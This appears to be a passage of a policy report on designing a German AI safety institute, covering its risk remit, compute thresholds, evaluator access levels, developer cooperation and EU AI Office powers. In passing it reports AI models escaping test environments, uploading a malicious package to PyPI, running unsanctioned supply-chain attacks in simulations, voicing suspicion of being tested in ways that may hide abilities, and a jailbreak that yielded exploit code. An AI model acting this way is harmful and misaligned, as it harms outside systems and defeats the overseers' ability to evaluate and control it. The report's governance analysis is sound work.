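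The August announcement was wider and included the task of judging opportunities as well as risks. According to the website Fame Systems, the Digital Ministry also pointed to loss of control and to possible threats to the economy, society and democracy. If that account is accurate, the government has moved towards Bitkom's list, since a threat to democracy could well include mass manipulation. It has not adopted the researchers' list, though the BNetzA's responsibility for safety could still bring in medical AI and autonomous cars, and the ministries have promised to add subjects in the second phase.

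The task of judging opportunities conflicts with Bitkom's call for mission discipline, at least if the task includes assessing competitiveness. How much the conflict matters depends on what the ministries mean by opportunities. If they mean something modest, the task adds almost no work, because many tests reveal a benefit and a danger together. For example, a model that finds a decades-old security hole can help an attacker exploit it and the software's owner fix it, and the institute can report both from the same test.

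On a more ambitious reading, the institute would forecast which German industries stand to gain from a model. That would require economists and company data, and it would compete with testing for money. Staff who had just praised a model's benefits could also feel pressure to soften an alarming test result. Ministers do need to weigh benefits against dangers, for instance when they decide whether public hospitals should use a model, but they can get the economic advice from people who are not involved in the safety tests.

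### Which models count

Agreeing on a list of risks would not settle which models the institute should examine. Pralle and colleagues count this among the open questions in Germany. There are three obvious ways to choose the models.

A capability definition selects models by what they can do, while a computing threshold selects them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The Bletchley Declaration's description of frontier models is a capability definition, and it also covers some narrow systems. The AI Act uses both approaches to define its category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The category covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and the Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also add models trained with fewer operations.

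Engineers often estimate the training computation *C* of a language model with a rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor is 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold.

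The three approaches give different results for four kinds of model:

| Model | Capability definition | Threshold of 10^25 operations | AI Act category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship chatbot model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Open-weight model some months behind | Covered if "near the frontier" has a generous meaning | Depends on its size and training | Same as the threshold, unless the Commission adds it |
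| Genome model that could help design pathogens | Covered only if the definition includes specialised models | Probably not covered | Not covered, because it is not general-purpose |
| Internal model never released | Covered | Covered, if outsiders learn of it | Generally not covered while its use is purely internal |

For the flagship model the choice of definition makes no difference, and the institute's only problem is getting access.

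The open-weight model is less capable than the flagship, but a criminal group may get more use out of it, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take it back. Pralle and colleagues therefore advise against restricting an institute's remit to proprietary models. Germany also has a practical reason to include open-weight models, because AISI Deutschland has no known access to unreleased models but can download and test open-weight ones without anyone's permission.

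A fixed computing threshold works badly for such models because training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability. An ability that first took 10^25 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. It would be just as dangerous, but well below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some abilities without the computation that first produced them.

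Genome language models learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Pralle and colleagues cite them as specialised models that could create risks comparable to those of the largest general-purpose models, in this case by helping someone design a dangerous pathogen. Training a genome model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion letters of DNA would take about 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the same rule of thumb, roughly a fifth of the Act's threshold. The Commission could not simply add the model to the category either, because the Act requires a general-purpose model to be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

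Pralle and colleagues conclude that an institute concerned with national security should look beyond the Act's category, and that its remit should not depend on today's model designs. They also recognise that a broad reading of "frontier" could overextend the institute. Software that predicts whether a chemical is poisonous might help a poisoner, but a good textbook might too, so the sensible test is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with existing tools. The British institute applied this test in biology by comparing novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet.

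But an evaluator can only find out how much a model adds to the risk by testing it, so the institute cannot decide entirely in advance which models to cover. It would need a quick first check to choose which specialised models to evaluate fully. It would also need biologists, whom an institute that began with cybersecurity may not have.

Models used only inside the company that developed them are the clearest reason not to limit an institute's remit to released models. Such models can still harm other companies. A thief can steal one, and the OpenAI model that reportedly attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was still being tested in a laboratory. Read literally, the Seoul Statement of Intent leaves internal models out, because it refers to "commercially and publicly available AI systems". The AI Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the Union market, which generally excludes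 purely internal use. Bitkom wants tests of current and coming models, which would include a model awaiting release but perhaps not one that its developer never means to sell.

A capability definition covers this model in principle, but an institute in Berlin cannot apply it to a model it does not know exists. A computing threshold is most useful in this case, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, long before anyone can measure what the model can do. The developer could notify the institute on that basis, and the institute could then ask for a test. For now, a German institute would depend on the developer's goodwill to agree to one.

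## Research body or regulator: the dispute over access to models

A developer's willingness to show its models to an institute may depend on what the institute, or the agency that houses it, could do with the results. Industry associations in Germany therefore want a research body without regulatory power. Critics answer that an institute that depends on developers' goodwill cannot speak freely or make anyone act on its findings. Both sides speak of "access", which can mean anything from a customer's account to a copy of the model.

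### What each level of access reveals

A tester without access to a model can still read what its developer publishes. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, studied the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's technical report on the two models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. Its stated aim was to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to evaluate the models. Such a review can expose a gap in a developer's account, but it cannot show whether the rest is true.

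A tester using the public product learns what ordinary customers can get a model to do, but the safeguards may hide what it is capable of. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, several independent organisations could not evaluate it fully. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused some of their prompts and that others went to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%, so testers would have learned little about Fable 5 from a score.

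Software can also send requests to a model through a programming interface. The developer can switch off the filters for a particular tester or supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The tester can then measure what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The output sometimes includes the model's written reasoning, which can show whether the model failed a task or declined to try.

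A black-box tester can discover rare behaviour only by trying again and again. Grey-box access opens part of the model's inner workings, including the probability that it gives to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in view of the tokens before it:

*P*(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a dangerous answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.4, the chance of the whole answer is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500. A black-box tester would probably need thousands of attempts to see it once, while a grey-box tester can calculate that probability in a single pass. However, the calculation covers only that exact wording, and the model could express the same content in many other ways. Grey-box access may also let the tester train the model further on chosen data, which can bring out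 abilities that the safety training had hidden.

Testers may get only a programming interface to an unreleased model, but the developer can still act on their results before customers or attackers get the model. Testing time is often short. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for model makers, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. But during a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators did not test.

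White-box access extends to the model's weights and its internal activity while it runs. Testers can search that activity for signs of dishonesty, or alter the model to uncover an ability that no prompt had revealed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, logs and company documents. Testers can use this material to check the developer's own claims and see, for example, whether it reported only results from tests with the safeguards on. Outside testers often get only black-box access, and the developer decides how much access they get. UK AISI has had more than this in at least some of its work, for which it says Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

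Developers also have security reasons, unrelated to regulation, to be cautious about giving outsiders access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft, stolen log-in details and leaked methods of getting past safeguards among the risks. The report, which the British defence think tank RUSI published with support from Google, draws on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. Testers can reduce some of these risks by working through the developer's servers, which keeps the weights inside the company. But developers may still refuse access to an institute that cannot keep a model secure, even if it has no power to fine them. Bitkom therefore calls secure infrastructure a precondition for access.

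### The argument for a body without powers

Bitkom wants the German institute's mandate to explicitly exclude regulation, and Pralle and colleagues largely share its reasoning. Useful tests of frontier models require confidential access, which developers grant voluntarily. Developers will grant less access to a body that can punish them, or that might inform an authority that can. On this reasoning, the institute should be separate from the regulators.

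An institute needs confidential access for only some tasks. It can test open-weight models and released products without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's help to measure the full ability of a closed model or to warn a government about a model before its release. Governments say they want institutes for these last two tasks.

Developers have a reason to cooperate voluntarily. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to their models, and that the researchers found previously unknown weaknesses and attack techniques. Companies want to learn of such flaws before criminals exploit them. Bitkom believes that developers share unreleased models with UK AISI because they benefit from its expertise. If so, a new institute with no record of finding flaws has little to offer developers at first, whatever its legal mandate.

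The claim that developers give less access to bodies with power is harder to establish. The BSI appears to be an example. In April 2026 its president, Claudia Plattner, said the agency had not been able to test Claude Mythos Preview but had gained some insight into how it worked by talking to its developers, according to ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic*. Of the eight European cybersecurity authorities that Politico asked about the model, only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. In late October the BSI was still in contact with the company but had not yet tested the model itself.

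UK AISI, which cannot impose fines or bans, published its results on the same model within a week of the announcement. The contrast fits the premise, but regulatory power is only one difference between the two bodies. The British institute also had a large specialist staff, finished cyber ranges and a working relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic may have chosen it because it was the government body outside the United States best able to test the model.

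### A refusal in London

UK AISI's experience shows that a lack of regulatory power does not guarantee an institute access to models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and did not let the institute test it beforehand, although similar American organisations received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on Financial Times reporting, says this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and inside the institute.

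Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American technology companies. Retaliation is another possible explanation, because the institute had recently published its account of the incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people online, but no evidence of it has come to light. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that only a week earlier the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release.

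In November the institute was again among the outside bodies that tested a new Anthropic model before release, the one behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Its earlier exclusion shows that even the most experienced institute in Europe can lose access for a whole version without an explanation, though one missed model is thin evidence of a trend.

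Outsiders cannot easily find out how often this happens. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release, as Google had done with Gemini 3. The government replied that it did not give a running commentary on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This secrecy may reassure developers, but it also hides their refusals to give access.

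### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government cut off all access to two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

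On 12 June the government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Access to both models resumed on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

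Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models and found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the government reacted drastically to a modest finding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in ordinary programming work.

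The episode showed that European institutes depend on American decisions for access to models, even if they are separate from their own regulators. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so an agreement between Anthropic and a European institute would not by itself have kept the models available. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government on wider access to Mythos 5 for international partners. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an executive order of early June had also provided for developers to voluntarily let the American government preview certain models before any other trusted partner. Johannes Schätzl, a digital policy specialist of the German Social Democrats, concluded that states could dictate the availability of the most powerful models. According to osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk*, he wanted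 a stronger BSI and stronger research institutions that could analyse such models independently.

However, blocking access to a closed model prevents independent analysis. German engineers could have kept testing an open-weight model they had already downloaded, but their skills could not have restored access to Fable 5.

The episode is also evidence against the premise that developers give less to bodies that can punish them. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated American government partners expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and computing power for their research. The American institute tests models and is not a regulator, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so any developer would see it as close to one.

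Germany cannot simply copy this. The US government could stop Anthropic's worldwide business within a day, but the German government has no comparable power over an American company. Pressure may also make cooperation less useful, because a company that is forced to cooperate can hand over only what the order names, while a willing one may point out a weakness the testers would not have thought to look for. Companies' fear of punishment is therefore a plausible obstacle for a small institute abroad, though American practice shows that it is not inevitable.

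### The German nucleus as the hard case

AISI Deutschland is meant to be a research body, but its first staff come from the BSI and the BNetzA, which both have enforcement powers. In July 2026, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved the law that makes the BNetzA the central authority for the AI Act (Pappelbaum 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*).

Pralle and colleagues describe how information could pass from the institute to a body that can punish a developer. Suppose a company lets AISI Deutschland test an unreleased model, and the test shows that users can easily get round its safeguards. A BNetzA engineer working in the nucleus reads the result. The BNetzA does not supervise the model, but it supervises products built on it, such as an assistant for a job centre. It can ask the European Commission to use its powers over the model's maker where this is necessary and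 proportionate to help with the BNetzA's own surveillance tasks. The Commission, which can compel an evaluation, could then open a case prompted by a voluntary test.

The BNetzA would have to connect the finding to one of its own tasks, and the Commission could decline to act. Pralle and colleagues present this route as something developers may worry about and do not claim that it has been used. The worry can still deter developers from granting access, because they have to decide before they know how the authorities will behave. An ordinary duty of secrecy would not remove the worry, since companies fear a well-informed regulator more than publication. An official who has seen a confidential result knows which documents to demand, even if the result is never disclosed.

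The BSI's position is awkward for a different reason. In October 2026 Plattner called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient and accused its leading companies of a lax attitude to security, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). That is a legitimate view for the head of a cybersecurity agency, but the BSI also provides half of a research institute that depends on voluntary help from the same companies.

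### Passing on only general findings

Pralle and colleagues suggest limiting what the institute shares with its two parent authorities, the BSI and the BNetzA. It might give them only general findings about the risks of frontier models and withhold confidential information about particular developers that they could use for regulation. For example, it could report that the newest models can take over a poorly defended company network without human help, but not which company's model did so in an unreleased version or which trick defeated its safeguards.

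General findings are enough for much protective work. If a hospital learns that attackers need hours instead of weeks to exploit a security hole, it can speed up its updates without knowing which model made the attacks faster. The barrier would also give developers a simple promise they could write into an access agreement.

Sharing only general findings would work less well when the warning depends on the details. If the institute found in a confidential test that one model tended to break out of its test environment, it could tell the BSI only that some models do this. The BSI would then know too little to help the platforms that this model might attack. A general finding issued soon after a known test may also identify the developer, because so few companies build frontier models.

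In the first phase, the barrier would have to separate staff by task, because an engineer who tests models for the institute and then works on a BNetzA case would still know the test results. The two authorities would need to assign people to the institute full time, store its results in separate systems and exclude these people from related enforcement cases afterwards. This is difficult for a nucleus that borrows its experts from a small pool. A separate institution with its own employees would make the barrier easier to maintain, but it would still need rules on what information it may share with enforcement staff.

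### What dependence on goodwill costs

Those who distrust voluntary access argue that it puts the tester in a weak position. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a company too strongly may endanger its next test. The company can mention the government's test in its own report without disclosing the findings, its response to them, or whether the institute thought that response adequate. The government's name then makes the model seem more credible than the test may justify.

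*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar but broader complaint. It argues that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely determine what outsiders test and what the public hears. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees, and tension over the publication of findings soon followed. Kalkar and her co-authors work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in a larger role for them. A state institute avoids one of the conflicts they describe, because the developer does not pay for its tests.

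The record of UK AISI only partly supports the fear of self-censorship. On 28 September 2026, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach victims through software they trust. In November, OpenAI nevertheless let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Anthropic also resumed working with the institute after the dispute over Mythos 5.1. So far, public criticism has not led either company to end the institute's access permanently. However, this record cannot show what the institute toned down or left out.

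A more serious weakness is that developers have no duty to act on what an institute finds. The institute could publish its finding on GPT-6 Astra, but it could not require OpenAI to retrain the model or delay anything. Developers do fix many of the flaws that testers report, particularly when the fix is cheap and protects their product. The difficult case is a finding that would cost a company months of sales. So far, there is no publicly known case under voluntary cooperation in which an institute's finding made a developer hold back a major model against its wishes.

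*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, judges the British institute similarly. It rates the institute's accountability as adequate because of its published reports and open testing software, but considers the voluntary regime its clearest failure. The study adds that compulsory evaluation would be necessary but not sufficient if a model can conceal its abilities from testers. This concern has become more pressing with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Of all recent Claude models, these two most often voiced a suspicion that they were in a test, which Anthropic admits makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A legal right to test a model helps with this problem only if testers get enough time and access to examine more than the model's answers.

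### Compulsory tests and guarantees between states

One remedy is to have the institute test models and leave decisions about their release to a regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies be required to share the results of their own safety tests, and that independent bodies such as the institutes eventually test the models as well. A regulator would use the results to decide whether a high-risk model may go on the market. If the tests did not show acceptable safety, the regulator could demand further tests, stronger safeguards or more training.

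The institute itself would still have no powers under this scheme, but its findings would have consequences. The scheme also gives up the promise to keep results from regulators, on which voluntary access is supposed to rest. It can therefore work only if the law obliges developers to submit their models, because companies would have good reason to refuse voluntary tests if every result went to a regulator.

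American states have begun to experiment with such duties. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. California's law of September 2026 creates an official designation for independent evaluators but does not require companies to hire one, according to Kalkar and colleagues. It is too early to compare the results. In Germany, the TÜV inspection companies also demanded that frontier AI be tested independently instead of manufacturers being trusted, according to *Frontier-KI* in the publication *manage it*. The TÜV companies would gain from such a rule because they would be likely candidates to run the tests.

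No domestic law protects an institute from an order like the one of June 2026. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts, and that they list the loss of frontier AI in their national risk registers. For AISI Deutschland, a guarantee might be an American promise to exempt partner institutes from future export controls. Washington could break the promise in a crisis, but an exemption agreed in advance would at least prevent a hurried order from cutting off the institute by accident.

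### A fixed route from finding to authority

Wählisch wants Germany to settle in advance what happens when the institute discovers a serious threat. The government would have to decide which authority can demand a correction, when the BSI, the BNetzA or the EU AI Office must be involved, and when to inform the public. He warns that without such a procedure, technically impressive research may have no effect.

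A fixed route for passing on details can coexist with the barrier that Pralle and colleagues propose, which holds them back, if the route is a narrow exception. Ordinary results would stay with the institute and the developer. A finding above an agreed level of severity would go, with the necessary details, to a named authority within a set time, and the developer would know this before handing over the model. Some companies might still refuse, but a limited risk set out in the agreement should deter them less than the vague possibility that any result might reach a regulator.

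Judging severity is the hard part. After the June episode, Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreak severity and began to develop it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that only reproduces what weaker models already do would score low on the first criterion.

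An institute could borrow these criteria, but it should do the scoring itself, because a developer benefits from a low score for its own product. The scale covers only jailbreaks, so the institute would need separate criteria for loss of control, such as a model deceiving its testers or attacking outside systems unprompted.

An agreed procedure could protect developers as well as the public. In June the American government went from a report about one bypass to a worldwide shutdown in a few days, and later accepted a better filter as part of the solution. Under an agreed procedure, the authorities would first have checked whether other models could do the same, and then asked the company for a repair. For a more dangerous finding, it could lead quickly to a formal demand from an authority with the power to make one.

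Public reporting can be limited. Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluation record to identify the version tested, the conditions, and anything the evaluators had to leave out, and they would not automatically apply a result to a later version. If AISI Deutschland published a short record of this kind after each release, with a sentence on whether it considered the developer's response adequate, a company could no longer cite the test as a general endorsement. The institute could still withhold dangerous details.

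## National institutes and the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a provider that refuses. If it uses this power well and shares what it learns, member states will have less reason to build their own institutes. How much less depends on the expertise available to the Commission and on whether national governments need answers that an EU body cannot give them.

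### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act divides enforcement between the member states and the Commission. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a hybrid model. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. A national authority such as Germany's BNetzA cannot order a developer to hand over a model.

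The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but left the main powers over models in place. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that it also gave the AI Office new investigatory powers and more AI systems to supervise, including those on very large online platforms.

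The European Commission's mildest power over AI models is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement, can ask the Commission to make such a request when the panel needs the information for its own tasks.

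If the AI Office cannot tell from documents whether a provider complies, it can evaluate the provider's model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at Union level, particularly after the scientific panel issues a formal warning, known as a qualified alert. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations.

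The Act describes the required access loosely, as programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the testers' activity, because a company that could watch a test might prepare its next model for it. Outside testers who depend on voluntary agreements rarely get this much access.

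The same regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an outside expert shares ownership, management or staff with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months, before appointing them. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly and find other experts through an open call or a tender.

When an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. A provider that does not comply risks a fine. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures even before formal proceedings begin. The Commission can then keep a model off the market if there is a risk of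 serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap would be €600 million. A provider can be fined just for refusing access to a model, but it has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

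The providers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has since held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the providers. The Commission describes these talks as its first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. No compulsory model evaluation appears to have become public so far.

The dialogues give the AI Office one advantage over a national institute. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Office should learn of a coming model that an institute in Berlin might not know about. But the Act does not require providers to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. To formally demand access, the Commission must state a legal basis, reasons and a deadline, and must also consult the AI Board. British testers had GPT-6.2 Astra for four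 days before its release, and the Commission could hardly complete its procedure in that time if the provider objected.

### Who would do the testing

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). That figure overstates its capacity for testing, because most of its six units deal with other matters, such as robotics, health and the promotion of AI. The AI safety unit has 38 people, and the unit for regulation and compliance has 34. The British institute has more than 250 staff and does not have to enforce any law.

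Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, counts only about 35 people who work on enforcement. She wants them to focus on the few companies developing the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU budget for 2027. If all 38 went to these two units, the units would have 110 people between them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone.

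The Office gets additional expertise from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel's members can warn the Office about a model and help interpret results, but the Office still needs employees to build and run the test environments.

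The Office has hired outside firms to help with cyber risks. In November 2026 a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini took on threat modelling, the development of evaluation tools and technical assessments on demand. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* lists the consultancy Wavestone and the French testing laboratory LNE as the other members. The private firms are meant to help create and update tests faster than state bodies could alone. But large consultancies may also work for AI developers, so the Commission will have to check their contracts closely if it wants them to test a particular model.

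LNE also belongs to INESIA, the French institute, so the contract shows that a national body's specialists can work for the EU without moving to Brussels. The drawback is that LNE will be helping a regulator with enforcement, which institutes usually try to avoid.

In July the European Commission announced a call to establish an "EU evaluation capacity" that would cover cybersecurity and start work in 2027. According to its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the capacity is meant to contribute to the AI Office's regulatory work by strengthening third-party assessment of AI. The announcement gives no budget or staff numbers.

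### ENISA and the frontier models

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained frontier models before the AI Office is known to have demanded any. On 10 September 2026, Commission digital affairs spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it. He added that the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Next Web took him to mean that ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra as well (*EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*), but the statement AFP quotes confirms only access to that model.

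OpenAI moved much faster than Anthropic. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI was already in talks with the Commission in May about a model that could find and exploit security holes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided around the end of May to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations. ENISA then waited more than three months.

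Anthropic was not solely responsible for the delay. In June the European side still had to set up a framework for secure access, according to a source close to the talks cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The American export controls then interrupted access to the model worldwide. The security concern was reasonable. One day before Regnier's statement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during wrongly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. An agency that tests such a model without adequate barriers could cause a similar incident.

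Political pressure may have helped. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six groups had called for ENISA to get access, and a parliamentary committee had invited Anthropic to a hearing. The company declined because of the short notice. The Commission has not said whether this pressure influenced the outcome.

The tests are better evidence of what negotiation can achieve than of the AI Act at work, although The Next Web presents them as an early example of the Act's effect. Anthropic offered access two months before the Commission could compel it, and the Act does not give ENISA that power. The terms also reflect negotiation. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It is unclear whether "defence" includes simulated attacks like those on the British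 cyber ranges, or which safeguards were active in ENISA's version. If the filters were on, the agency may have learned less about the model's underlying ability than the British institute usually does.

By October ENISA was also testing models from the French developer Mistral. A spokesperson said the agency was particularly interested in how well the models could find, repair and exploit security holes, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). No results appear to be public, so it is hard to judge how deeply ENISA can examine a model.

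ENISA and the Commission are writing a blueprint for access to advanced models, which should help public and private organisations in Europe obtain them for cybersecurity. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are also building a secure platform with simulated environments, due by the end of 2026. It is meant to teach operators in energy, health, transport and other critical sectors how to use AI safely. The platform could also be used to evaluate models for dangerous abilities, but that would require specialists in cyberattacks.

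### What a national government still needs

Pralle and colleagues see room for national institutes alongside the AI Office because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and the AI Act ties systemic risk to the Union market. Fox and Leicht also want Germany to have an institute, as does Bitkom. The German government has said that its institute should complement the AI Act's framework rather than duplicate it.

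The Act may leave some national risks uncovered. Suppose a new model is unusually good at breaking into a program that only one country's tax offices use. An attack could paralyse that country's administration, but its effect on the Union market might be too small for the AI Office to investigate it as a systemic risk. A national institute could test the model against a copy of the program. The government would probably not want to send that copy, with its known weaknesses, to an agency that answers to 27 states.

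Advice to ministers also often depends on classified information. A situational assessment has to combine what a model can do with what the government knows about its own networks, its reserves and the plans of hostile states. Pralle and colleagues expect the German institute to exchange classified material, which is one of their reasons for placing it in Berlin.

Some tests may require classified information. An evaluator may need it, for example, to judge whether a model's instructions for building a nuclear weapon would work. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, is unlikely to share such information with a common European institute.

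Not all of these arguments support a complete national laboratory. The risks that the Commission lists for the most advanced models include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These are essentially the four risks that Bitkom wants the German institute to cover. The Act's legal test differs from a national security assessment, but a model's ability to help a novice build a weapon is the same in Portugal as in Poland, so one good measurement could serve both governments. Each government needs its own team to interpret the measurement, combine it with secret information and run additional tests where the country is unusually exposed.

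Fox and Leicht worry that allies might not share their findings in time, and this worry also applies to an institute in Brussels. The rules on enforcement proceedings protect companies' business secrets, so a national government cannot assume it would receive everything the Commission finds. A state that can test at least some models itself is better able to notice when a partner's report is incomplete.

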